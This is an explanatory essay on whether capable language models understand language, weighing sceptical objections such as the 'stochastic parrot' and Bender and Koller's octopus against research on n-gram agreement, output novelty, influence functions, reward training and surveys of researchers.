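# Do capable language models understand? The sceptical objections and the evidence since GPT-4

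## What do sceptics deny when they say language models do not understand?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. As of late 2026, language models have proved open conjectures and finished long software tasks. Many linguists, philosophers and computer scientists still deny that the models understand anything they write, while others in those fields think they do. They disagree partly about what the models can do and partly about what the word "understand" means.

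A motorist with a flat tyre asks a model how to change the wheel, and the model gives the right steps in the right order: park on firm, level ground, loosen the wheel nuts slightly, jack up the car, remove the nuts, swap the wheels, lower the car and tighten the nuts fully. A sceptic who says the model does not understand how to change a wheel could be denying any of several things, and the evidence that should change the sceptic's mind depends on which.

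### How a model learns to write about tyres

Software first splits text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model turns each number into a vector, a long list of values that marks a position in a space of many dimensions. Tokens that appear in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors, so "spanner" should be near "wrench". A mechanism called attention then adjusts each vector based on the surrounding text. In the tyre instructions, it can move the vector for "jack" towards lifting gear and away from playing cards.

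Pretraining is the stage at which the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. The mathematics is simple. As Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, sets it out, a language model assigns a probability to a whole sequence of tokens by multiplying together the probability of each token given all those before it:

P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

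After "loosen the wheel", a good model gives "nuts" a high probability and "curtains" almost none. When the model gives the true next token a low probability, training slightly changes its parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. To write, the program picks a token according to the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Nobody shows a language model a wheel during pretraining on text. Many sceptics base their case on this, arguing that a program that has learned only which tokens follow which has learned about text but nothing about wheels. Keller and Eisenmann argue that this inference rests on misconceptions about optimisation, and point out that researchers cannot predict a network's abilities from its training goal, data and design alone.

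In post-training, developers then train the model on examples of instructions and good responses, and adjust it towards answers that human raters prefer. They also train "reasoning" models to write out intermediate steps before answering. Whether any of this bears on understanding is disputed. Schüle holds that techniques such as human feedback mostly control the output and leave the model's representation of language largely unchanged, though he notes that other philosophers disagree.

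Some objections may be sound against a text-only model, which learns solely by predicting strings of text, but have little force against a system also trained on images. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller use "language model" in the strict, text-only sense. Current usage is looser. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to systems that also process images, computer code and commands to other software.

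Researchers can also examine the network's internal activity. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a property from that activity, such as whether the car in the story is currently on the jack. In a causal intervention, they edit the activity to see whether the output changes as they predicted.

### Four things "understanding" can mean

Understanding "wheel nut" might mean connecting the words with actual wheel nuts. This kind of connection is called grounding. Referential grounding makes a word or an internal state be about a particular thing or property in the world. Sensorimotor grounding links the word or state to perception and action. A garage robot that finds the nuts with a camera and turns them with a spanner has sensorimotor grounding for "wheel nut", but it may be unable to work out what to do when the jack sinks into mud.

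Changing a wheel in mud requires functional understanding, which is the ability to represent a subject so as to draw inferences, apply concepts and handle new cases, regardless of how the system is built or what it feels. One can test for it by asking why the nuts should be loosened before the car is raised. (Friction with the ground keeps the wheel from turning with the spanner.) *Understanding Understanding* (2024) offers a similar definition, based on the answers and explanations a system can give. A text-only model could in principle answer every such question without any contact with a wheel. It would then have functional understanding without sensorimotor grounding, whereas the robot has grounding without functional understanding.

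Some sceptics think that understanding language means taking part in a social practice in which people answer for what they say. A mechanic who tells a customer that the wheel nuts are tight has vouched for it, and she owes the customer an explanation if the wheel comes off. Bender also describes language as social. A magazine profile quoted in Language Hat's *linguist vs chatbots* has her describing it as "people speaking to each other, working together to achieve a joint understanding". If a new employee on a breakdown helpline reads out the steps for changing a wheel from a card, the caller can blame him for a wrong step, even though he has no idea why the nuts come first. A model may explain the order of the steps far better than he can, but a motorist with a complaint has to take it to the company that runs the model.

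Understanding can also mean consciously grasping meaning, the experience of taking in what a sentence means. A driver who has never opened a bonnet has this experience on reading "loosen the nuts", even if they can draw no useful conclusion from it. A machine might draw all the useful conclusions without experiencing anything. Philosophers who think that consciousness consists in the right functional organisation would doubt that inference and experience can be completely separated, but the distinction is clear enough to show that a test of inference does not automatically test experience.

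Two researchers who both say "models don't understand" may agree on very little else. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, separates inferential meaning, which concerns how sentences relate to one another, from referential meaning, which concerns what they are about. He also separates language models from chatbots trained on feedback. These distinctions allow 16 logically possible positions on whether the systems have semantics, and he finds people arguing for five of them.

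### The two camps, and what GPT-4 did to them

Quanta Magazine's oral history of the field (2025) dates the "understanding wars" to 2020 to 2022 and says they came to a head with a paper that imagined a language model as an octopus. In it, Bender and Koller argued that meaning cannot be learned from form alone, that is, from the marks or sounds of language without what they are about. In 2021, Bender and other co-authors introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a system that stitches together fragments of its training text. A precursor to these objections is John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without knowing the language.

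*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) is the standard account of the dispute. Mitchell and Krakauer describe one camp that believes the networks truly understand language and can reason in a general way, though not yet at a human level. This camp cited the quality of the models' text and their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Google's PaLM model often equalled or beat people on these tests.

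Sceptics reply that language models have no experience of the world and no mental models of it. They argue that the models' fluency impresses people because nobody has good intuitions about what statistical correlation can do at such a scale, and because people readily attribute minds to machines. This tendency to see minds in machines is called the Eliza effect, after a simple 1960s chatbot that fooled some of its users.

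Mitchell and Krakauer illustrate the sceptical side with the word "tickle". A model can use the word but has never felt the sensation, and they argue that understanding a tickle means linking the word to a sensation rather than to another word. The example is vivid partly because it combines two denials. A model has no skin, so it lacks sensorimotor grounding, and it presumably feels nothing, so it lacks conscious grasp. "Wheel nut" is a better test case because very little of what matters about a wheel nut is a feeling, so an argument that works for tickles may not apply to it.

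Sceptics also give a reason to distrust test scores. BERT, an earlier language model, came close to human performance on a test of whether a statement fits an argument. Researchers then found that words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer. When they rewrote the test to remove these cues, BERT did little better than chance.

Mitchell and Krakauer raised three questions. Is it a category error to speak of understanding in language models at all? If it is not, do the models build something like the concepts people use, including causes and effects? If they do not, could enormous systems of correlations still produce abilities equivalent to human understanding, or a new kind of understanding that people lack? Mitchell and Krakauer thought the available methods were inadequate to answer these questions, since a test that is a fair proxy for general ability in a person may not be one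 in a machine. They called for new ways of revealing the mechanisms behind different kinds of understanding, and for a broader concept of understanding that would cover both people and machines.

Their questions have held up better than their verdict on the models of the time, which were GPT-3, PaLM and the first ChatGPT. They wrote that, apart from "limited sparks", these models lacked the abilities that concepts give people, such as robust generalisation and reasoning about what would have happened otherwise.

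GPT-4 came out in the month Mitchell and Krakauer's article reached print. Sébastien Bubeck, then at Microsoft, and his colleagues reported early experiments with it in a 2023 paper, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. As the title shows, the claim had moved from good marks on language tests to the beginnings of general ability. Until then, a sceptic could treat a model's blunders and its lack of understanding as the same observation. Mitchell and Krakauer had called brittleness, meaning unpredictable errors and poor generalisation, a key sign that AI systems did not understand.

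Language models came to blunder less often. Keller and Eisenmann describe how they exhausted one language benchmark after another and then reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Sceptics who had based their case on models' failures therefore needed new failures to cite, while those who had argued that models lack reference, accountability or experience could accept every result without changing their position.

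The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) records Bender and Bubeck's public debate on the question, held on 25 March 2025, two years after GPT-4. Bender argued that people who use language draw on context and on cues from the speaker, whereas training exposes a model only to the form of words. She said a chatbot makes sense to its users because they are the ones interpreting its output. In her view, the claim that it understands is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. That evidence must include open access to the training data, because without it, output that looks like reasoning may only show how closely the system models its data.

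Bubeck, by then at OpenAI, held that "understanding is in the eye of the beholder". He pointed to models that had gone from school mathematics to problems that no person could solve alone, but he argued that benchmarks do not show understanding and that one can judge it only by questioning a system and seeing how deep it goes. He also suggested that people ask whether a chatbot has helped them to understand something. He called understanding a continuum on which the models are both parrot and spark.

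So neither speaker thought a benchmark could settle the matter, but they differed over what could. In the tyre example, Bubeck would keep asking about mud, slopes and missing nuts until the model's answers failed, and Bender would ask how many pages of the training text covered those problems. A good experiment would combine the two tests. Bubeck's other suggestion is less helpful, because a printed manual can also help a motorist understand how to change a wheel.

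### What researchers say when asked

The figure commentators cite most often comes from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of specialists in natural-language processing (NLP) conducted in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed that some generative model "trained only on text", with enough data and computing resources, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Agreement rose to 67% for models with access to images or data from sensors and machinery. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure how well a model understands.

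The words "some", "could" and "non-trivial sense" make the statement easy to accept, yet about half the respondents rejected it. Taken literally, a "no" is a claim about every text-only model that anyone could ever build, so one model's success does not necessarily refute it.

The even split may partly reflect who replied. The survey received 480 complete responses, the figure Mitchell and Krakauer give, but the published results cover only the 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the preceding three years. They were about 5% of those eligible. Americans made up 58% of them, compared with 35% of the members of the field's professional association, and 61% of respondents in the United States agreed with the statement, compared with 31% in Europe. Michael and colleagues also deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use the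 word as they thought the field should.

*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a later survey, completed by 303 researchers in language processing, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields between November 2024 and January 2025. One question listed 13 criteria of intelligence and asked which of them current systems such as ChatGPT lacked. Only 36% said these systems lacked language understanding, which the paper interprets as a change since 2022.

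That comparison is unreliable because the earlier statement was about what a text-only model could do in principle, while the newer question was about existing products that had been through post-training. An unticked box is also weak evidence that a respondent thinks ChatGPT has the property, since 47% did not tick "embodiment" as something it lacks. On the broader question of whether current systems are intelligent, 29% of respondents said yes. About 56% of students said yes, while about 77% of senior researchers said no. All of them were judging models that are now nearly two years old.

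Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, surveyed 105 people on a related question, whether language models can know things. About half of the respondents were philosophers and about a third were computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 54% said that models do not currently know anything and 11% said that they do. Among the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. Both groups were more favourable when asked whether models could know things in theory, and 55% of the computer scientists said yes.

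The two groups also preferred different definitions of knowledge, and Fierro and colleagues show that the same model can know something under one definition but not under another. They asked Llama 3 about platypuses, and it answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not. If knowledge requires consistent beliefs, the model does not know that platypuses are mammals, but if it requires a true belief with a sound justification, the model does, because it could explain the reasons correctly.

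The same is true of the tyre, so it helps to take the objections one at a time. The table shows what each objection denies and whether better performance could count against it.

| Objection | What it denies | Does it predict failures? |
|---|---|---|
| Recombination (the "stochastic parrot") | That a model does more than recombine text it has seen | Yes, on problems unlike those in the training text |
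| Form without meaning (the octopus) | That a text-only model can learn meaning from form | In some versions, when a situation is new |
| Missing reference (symbol grounding) | That a model's words are about things in the world | Not by itself |
| Missing body | That a system can grasp words without perception and action | Yes, on physical matters that text describes badly |
| Shortcuts | That high scores on tests show understanding | Yes, once testers remove the cues |
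| No world model | That a model represents how things stand and change | Yes, where surface patterns run out |
| Program without intention (the Chinese Room) | That running a program is enough to mean or understand anything | No, it assumes flawless answers |
| No accountability | That a model answers for what it says | Hardly any |
| No consciousness | That a model has any experience of meaning | No |

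## Do language models only recombine text they have seen?

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from one paragraph of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). A parrot repeats sounds without knowing what they mean, and "stochastic" means involving chance. The paragraph explains why Bender, Gebru and colleagues expected readers to mistake a language model's output for the words of somebody who meant them. Their paper is mostly about the biased and undocumented training data, environmental damage and misdirected research that come with building ever larger models.

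### What the paragraph says

Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue that no communicative intent lies behind a language model's text. A mechanic who texts a customer "don't drive on that tyre" wants the customer to stay put, but on their view a language model wants nothing of the kind. They also argue that the text isn't based on a model of the world, so it does not report the tyre's condition. Nor is it based on a model of the reader's state of mind, such as a guess about whether the customer knows the tyre is flat. They contrast this with human conversation, in which people keep track of what the others believe and intend. They wrote that coherence is "in the eye of the beholder". Four years later, Bubeck used the same words about understanding and drew the opposite conclusion.

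Their reason is that the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener", and that the machine cannot do so. Salvaggio (2026), a writer and artist sympathetic to the paper, went through the paragraph line by line and raised the easy rebuttal that web text is full of people sharing thoughts with listeners. Salvaggio answers that the data preserves the form of those exchanges but not the intent behind them.

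That answer is more convincing about what writers intend than about the world they describe. Posts on a car breakdown forum may not record what a poster really wanted, but they do record that the jack sank, that the poster put a board under it and that the car then stayed up. Whether a network can build a model of jacks and boards from such records depends on the network, and researchers now look for such models inside it.

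"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it has observed, "according to probabilistic information about how they combine" and without reference to meaning. The word "haphazardly" fits poorly with "according to probabilistic information", since a model that gives "nuts" a probability of 0.98 after "loosen the wheel" is not choosing words haphazardly.

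The definition also sounds cruder than the rest of the paper. Bender, Gebru and colleagues knew they were describing more than a simple table of word sequences. They contrasted older n-gram models, which usually predict a word from the previous five or fewer, with transformers, the attention-based networks behind current models. Transformers take in much more text at once and can produce paragraphs that seem coherent.

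### Is it a description or a hypothesis?

Two of the paper's co-authors returned to the phrase in 2026. Bender wrote in May that it is a description, not an argument or an empirical hypothesis. She added that a model's output is a remix of its training text and rarely a copy. Margaret Mitchell (not the Mitchell of Mitchell and Krakauer) wrote in March that the phrase refers to language models, not "AI". She agreed that developers do not design the models to repeat text verbatim.

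Mitchell's restriction matters because a product such as ChatGPT combines a language model with search tools, calculators and filters. If the product multiplies correctly by calling a calculator, the right answer is poor evidence about the model's own arithmetic. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, has a further reason to avoid the wider term "artificial intelligence", which she argues does not refer to any coherent set of technologies. If she is right, a claim about AI in general has no clear subject.

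The phrase can be tested even if it is a description. "The jack is on firm ground" is a description too, and anyone can check it by looking. In 2021, Bender, Gebru and colleagues themselves supported their claim that no actual language understanding was taking place by citing experiments that removed giveaway cues from tests, like the one BERT failed.

The claim that language models "remix" text needs to specify the size of the pieces, because every English writer recombines English words. If the pieces are whole paragraphs, the claim is a serious criticism, and researchers can confirm or refute it by searching the training data. They can also measure how long the reused pieces are and how simple a rule would be enough to join them.

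Many people who use the phrase mean something else by it. Critics have separated at least seven claims that go under the name:

- A model is a table of which tokens tend to follow which.
- A model reaches right answers without the internal steps that make up reasoning.
- Training produces surface patterns that break down on unfamiliar problems.
- A model cannot revise its beliefs, because its parameters stay fixed after training.
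- A model cannot answer for what it says, so it takes no part in giving reasons.
- A model has no goals of its own.
- A model lacks consciousness, a soul or some other ingredient that computation cannot supply.

Each of these claims can be true or false independently of the others. A model that takes account of a correction during a conversation has revised something, even though its parameters have not changed. No performance could refute the claim about souls. A sceptic who loses the argument about one claim can switch to another without either side noticing.

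Some critics of the list object that the 2021 paper never equated transformers with tables, and that it made only the weaker claim that a model fresh from pretraining does nothing except estimate the next token. They also point out that the list omits an objection central to Bender's work with Koller, that a model's words have no connection to things outside the text. Some sceptics offer these claims as findings about models, while others treat them as part of the definition of language use, so no machine could qualify, whatever it did.

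Of the seven, the claims about tables and surface patterns are the ones that concern recombination, and experiments can get at both.

### Why a table of observed text would not be enough

Strictly speaking, a language model with a fixed context window is a Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on its present state. Here the state is all the text in the window. This doesn't explain how the model gets its probabilities for the next word. The claim worth testing is that it in effect looks them up in a record of which words followed which in its training text.

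With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible five-token sequences is

50,000⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²³

Training sets contain trillions of tokens, very roughly 10¹³. A text of that length contains at most about 10¹³ different five-token sequences, or one in every 30 billion of those possible.

This count exaggerates the problem, because most possible sequences are gibberish, such as "nuts of of jack the". But even if grammar and sense leave only ten reasonable choices for each token, there are 10¹³ sensible sequences of thirteen tokens, as many as there are tokens in the training set, and ten million times more sequences of twenty tokens. If a motorist writes that the jack has sunk into wet sand beside a horsebox and the tide is coming in, the sentence is probably new, so a table of observed continuations would have no entry for it.

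N-gram models handle sequences they haven't seen by backing off. If the last seven tokens never occurred together in the training text, the model looks for the last six, then the last five, until it finds a match. It then predicts the token that most often followed that match, so it is literally stitching together pieces of its training text. If transformers did much the same thing, their predictions should agree with those of a back-off model.

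*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) compared a transformer's predictions with those of simple rules based on n-gram statistics from its training data. The transformer had 160 million parameters and was trained on simple children's stories. On about 22,000 predictions from stories held back from training, a back-off rule using up to seven tokens of context chose the same most likely next token as the transformer 56.7% of the time. With up to five tokens, the figure was 54.6%, so the longer contexts added little.

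Nguyen also tried more flexible rules. After "the tired dog", for example, a rule could ignore "tired" or accept any word in its place. For each prediction, Nguyen picked the rule, out of up to 378, whose probabilities came closest to the transformer's. Agreement rose to 78%, or 79% with a different measure of closeness. On Wikipedia text it was 68%.

The 56.7% is a fairer measure of stitching than the higher figures, which are generous because they come from picking the best of several hundred rules after seeing the model's answer. Nguyen calls the result of that selection a description and not an explanation, because the method does not predict which rule will fit. The back-off rule behind the 56.7% disagreed with a tiny transformer on more than four tokens in ten, in stories simple enough for small children.

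Early in training, the transformer's predictions became more like those of the simple rules. Later they moved away from rules that use four tokens or fewer but kept moving closer to rules that use six or seven. Nguyen thinks leading models clearly go well beyond such rules, since token matching will not produce a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics.

### How much of the output is copied?

A model might still copy long passages from its training text, even if no simple rule predicts which ones. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) built a tool that searches a training set for sequences of any length, and used it mainly on Pythia, a family of open models. Sequences longer than four tokens were less likely to be new in the models' text than in human writing, while shorter sequences were more likely to be new. Models produced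 less new text when they were larger or when their settings restricted them to their most likely tokens.

These results support the sceptics and fit Bender's word "remix" well. The comparison slightly overstates how original the human writers are, because the search covers all of the model's training text but not everything those writers have read. A phrase that a person borrowed from a text outside the search counts as new.

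Novel text is also easy to produce, because a string of random tokens is almost entirely new. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) therefore combines a text's originality, o, with its quality, q, in a harmonic mean, 2oq / (o + q). A text with originality 0.9 and quality 0.1 scores 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.5.

String matching cannot detect paraphrase, however. It would count "slacken the fixings prior to elevating the vehicle" as original, although thousands of web pages give the same advice in plainer words. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, compared meanings instead. They converted the complete training data of two families of small models, SmolLM and SmolLM2, into vectors and found the 100 passages nearest to each output. They then compared pieces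 of 50 to 500 tokens more closely and divided each similarity score by the typical score for human writing from outside the training data. A score of 1 means the output is about as close to the training data as that human writing is, and a higher score means it is less novel.

When the models continued a passage by a human author, SmolLM scored about 1 and SmolLM2 scored slightly higher. With no passage to continue, both stayed closer to their training data. Davydov and colleagues conclude that the models reuse material over much longer stretches than string matching had suggested. Correct answers to school mathematics problems were also close to the training data, probably because there are few ways to write a correct solution. The larger SmolLM2 models were less novel than the smaller ones, consistent with Merrill and colleagues' findings. Training on instructions made the output more novel.

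An example from Davydov and colleagues shows how hard these scores are to interpret. Asked what happens if you swallow gum, a SmolLM2 model without instruction training answered that it is not harmful, and scored 4.88. The instruction-trained version warned of a blockage in the digestive system and scored 0.51, which counts as far more original. They counted both answers as correct, but the reference answer is that the gum will pass through, so the less original answer was better advice.

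All of these models are far smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, whose developers mostly keep the training data secret. If the trend with size continues, the leading models may reuse more text than the small ones. They may also be better at working things out, since a system can do both. Studies of copying cannot separate the two.

### Which documents lie behind a reasoned answer?

A pupil can recite the height of Everest only if they have seen it before, but they can use a method they were taught to work out a sum whose answer they have never seen. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for the same difference in two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters.

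The direct way to measure a document's effect is to remove it from the training data, train the model again and see what changes. This is far too expensive to do for millions of documents, so Ruis and colleagues estimated the effect with an influence function:

influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. The gradient ∇L(x, θ) describes how document x affects them during training, and the gradient ∇f(θ) describes how the model's answer changes when they change. H describes the curvature of the training loss, which determines how far a document's gradient shifts the parameters. A document has a high positive score if its effect on the parameters makes the answer more probable.

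Ruis and colleagues scored 5 million documents by how much they influenced two models' answers to questions, using 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions for each model. The reasoning questions were easy maths problems, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points or solving a linear equation. For factual questions, the answer appeared in at least one of the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For reasoning questions, it appeared 7.4% of the time with the smaller model and never with the larger.

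The sample did contain answers to reasoning questions. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search of part of the sample found intermediate steps in documents outside the top 500. The documents that ranked high often showed how to solve that type of problem. For the slope questions, documents that give the method in code or algebra reached the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced one slope question tended to influence the others in the same way, whatever the numbers were. Ruis and colleagues found no such pattern for most of the factual questions.

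They conclude that the models reasoned by applying procedures learned from many documents, not by retrieving answers. If so, the models reuse methods as well as strings. A page that explains how to find a slope by dividing the change in y by the change in x does not contain the slope of a line it never mentions, so the model has to calculate it from that line's numbers.

The main weakness is the sample, which was 2.5 billion tokens out of the trillions in a modern training set, so the documents that mattered may have been outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because answers inside the sample had so little influence, but they describe their results as evidence rather than proof. They also left fine-tuning out of the analysis, and they accept that models sometimes retrieve memorised answers.

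Influence scores can also be wrong. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested a scoring method called MAGIC by removing pieces of training text, retraining small models and checking whether the predicted changes occurred. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, scores for a whole training run reached about 0.2. Scores for stretches of 100 training steps reached between 0.86 and 0.99, but the ranking of individual pieces in one run barely predicted their ranking in another. Patterns across kinds of text did carry over. This is a reason to put little trust in the rank of any single document in the Cohere study and more in its finding about kinds of document, although *MathaMAGICal* tested a different method on much smaller models.

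Their experiment also tests recombination more cleanly, because they wrote the arithmetic in the training data themselves. They trained a model with 152 million parameters on a mixture of web text and arithmetic that included problems of the form "multiply, then add" but none of the form "add, then multiply". They tested it on 200 problems of the missing form, such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying by 3. The model solved all 200 a third of the way through training, while models with no arithmetic in their training data solved none.

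Lee and colleagues also took a copy of the model that was just starting to learn the skill and continued its training without worked examples. It solved none of the 200 problems. When they instead removed the same amount of text at random, it solved 148. The worked examples had the same layout as the test, so removing them may have kept the model from learning the layout as well as the method.

A sceptic can fairly reply that the model had practised both operations and only had to chain them in a new order. The skill also held only within the range of numbers used in training. But to reach 156, the model still had to get 52 from the addition and use it in the multiplication. If this counts as recombination, the model is recombining operations rather than text, which is also how children learn long division.

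### What changes when developers train with rewards

Pretraining rewards a model for matching its training text, including the mistakes. If 60% of web pages told motorists to tighten the wheel nuts fully while the car is still on the jack, a perfect predictor of web pages would give that bad advice 60% of the time. "It only predicts likely text" fairly describes the training goal at this stage.

In post-training by reward, the model writes an answer and a scoring system rates it, either by estimating what human raters would prefer or by checking something definite, such as the final number in a calculation. Training then makes the tokens of highly rated answers more probable, so good advice can become more probable even if it is rare on the web. The resulting probabilities no longer estimate how people write. Calling the model's output "likely text" then means only that this model is likely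 to produce it, and any writer's text is likely in that sense. The model also learns from its own answers, so some of the text it has "seen" was not written by a person.

A defender of the phrase can reply that rewards only select from what pretraining made available. The mathematics lends this some support. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its pretrained version. If the strength of the penalty is β, the ideal result gives an answer y, with reward R(y), the probability

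P_new(y) ∝ P_old(y) × e^(R(y)/β)

Suppose the correct answer starts with a probability of 1% and earns a reward of 1, all other answers earn 0, and β is 0.2. Training multiplies the correct answer's weight by e⁵, or about 148, which raises its probability to 60%. An answer that started with zero probability would stay at zero. But a transformer gives every possible sequence some probability, however small, so saying that training only selects among answers the model could already give rules out almost nothing.

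A footnote in the 2021 paper could support a better defence. In it, Bender, Gebru and colleagues consider systems that steer a model's output towards certain styles or topics, and deny that steering amounts to communicative intent. Their test is whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. Rewarding a model for correct sums does not make it accountable to anyone, so the denial of communicative intent could survive. The denial that the text reflects any model of the reader's mind is harder to defend. Salvaggio found it the hardest of the three denials to accept, because a whole industry uses human feedback to adjust models to an imagined reader.

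Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, defend the phrase without disputing what the models can do. They argue that what matters is in what sense the models work and whom this harms, and that better performance is no reason to update the criticism. A language model's proof of a previously unproved theorem is evidence against the claim that models can only repeat what somebody has already written, but it would not count against Ray and Guest's position.

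## Can meaning be learned from text alone?

A model might learn from text how to add and then multiply without learning what any of the words mean. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural-language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on form, the marks or sounds of language, cannot learn meaning. Their claim covers every system trained only to predict strings, regardless of its size or the amount of training text.

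### The argument step by step

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation, M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents, the things people want to bring about by saying something. M contains each pair (e, i) in which a speaker can use e to convey i. A mechanic who asks "Have you looked at that tyre?" may want information or want the driver to stop the car, so the sentence belongs to at least two pairs. They define understanding an expression as working out i from e.

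They also define conventional meaning, C ⊆ E × S, which pairs an expression with a standing meaning s, which stays constant across uses. The mechanic's question has the same standing meaning in both cases. The driver starts from that meaning and uses what he knows about her and the car to work out what she wants.

With these definitions, the argument runs as follows:

1. Understanding an expression means working out the communicative intent behind it.
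2. Communicative intents concern things outside language, such as tyres, bank accounts or imaginary worlds.
3. Standing meanings also connect language to something outside it, for example by giving a way to check whether a sentence is true.
4. The training data of a text-only model contains expressions but no intents, standing meanings or things.
5. Expressions alone carry too little information for a learner to work out M or C.
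6. A text-only model therefore cannot learn meaning.

Premise 4 is true by definition, so the argument depends on premise 5. That premise doesn't follow from premise 4, because learners can often work out things they never observe. A geologist can tell from scratches in rock which way a glacier moved ten thousand years ago. Text is also a trace of what people wanted to say and what they were talking about, and Bender and Koller accept that whatever a model learns reflects this. But the geologist has seen ice and rock, while a text-only model can compare text only with more text. Mathematics and experiments are needed to establish how far text narrows down what its words could mean.

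Bender and Koller also appeal to research on children, who learn words from people paying attention to the same thing as they are. They cite a study that mentions Dutch children who chose to watch German television but did not learn German. Television supplies pictures as well as speech, so the example suggests that children need interaction. But it is weak evidence about what a machine could learn from far more language than any child hears.

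### The octopus, the Java code and the photographs

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. O, a highly intelligent octopus that has never seen either island, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and it eventually learns to predict B's replies. O then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

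O handles small talk well because its purpose is mostly social. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks for suggestions. O does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. It may have noticed that these words appear in similar contexts to "mango" and "nail", so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did when A wrote about ropes and nails. A accepts the reply only because she makes sense of it herself. Later, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller hold that O cannot help, because the task requires accurately mapping words to real things, as well as reasoning and creativity.

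The bear example is weaker than it looks, because O never has to find a stick. A is holding the sticks and will connect O's words with them. O needs to know that a sharpened stick pierces and that a long one keeps a bear further away, and people write such facts down. If A and B never wrote about such things, O lacks the information, but a person who had never heard of bears would lack it too.

Bender and Koller also describe two narrower thought experiments that don't involve the islanders. In one, developers train a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The training includes no compiler and no examples of what any program does. The developers then ask the model to run a program. In the other, a model learns from English text and a huge collection of photographs, with nothing linking the two. The developers then show it a photograph and ask how many dogs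 are jumping. Bender and Koller call these tests "ridiculous" and unfair, but say the unfairness is the point because it draws attention to what the training data lacked.

The photograph test requires reference, since the model has to connect "dog" with the dogs in a picture. The Java test requires only functional understanding, because a program and its output are both strings and a model could pass without connecting any word to anything outside a computer. Success at running code would therefore show little about whether a model's word "dog" refers to dogs.

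### What the argument predicts

In *To Dissect an Octopus*, Julian Michael (2020) separates the claim that O has not learned meaning from the prediction that A will eventually expose O. Bender and Koller infer the prediction from the claim, so O's imagined failures illustrate their argument but do not support it. The prediction is also very weak, because it requires only that O eventually fail some test, and a model can pass a thousand tests without refuting it.

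Two appendices to Bender and Koller's paper describe tests of GPT-2, a text-only model with 774 million parameters. Bender and Koller gave it the start of a story in which a man with some sticks shouts that a bear is chasing him and a survivalist answers. In one continuation the survivalist tells him to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store, and in another to strap the sticks to his chest. GPT-2 also had to complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It gave seven, six, ten and five, and once it gave no number. Bender and Koller wrote that the sum was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

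That prediction failed the same year. Michael reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen tried the prompts on GPT-3, which got the arithmetic right and gave reasonable advice about the bear. GPT-3 was then a text-only model without post-training, so its correct arithmetic is a clear counterexample. Michael finds the bear advice less convincing, because Branwen had to engineer the prompt carefully and because roughly recalling official advice does not show the inventiveness that the scene was meant to illustrate.

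Michael also points out that GPT-2's failures were poor evidence in the first place. GPT-2 was trained to continue web text, and a web story about a man, a bear and some sticks may well be silly. People also write more about the unusual than the obvious, which is why "black sheep" is a common phrase. So a model could know that most sheep are white and still correctly predict "black".

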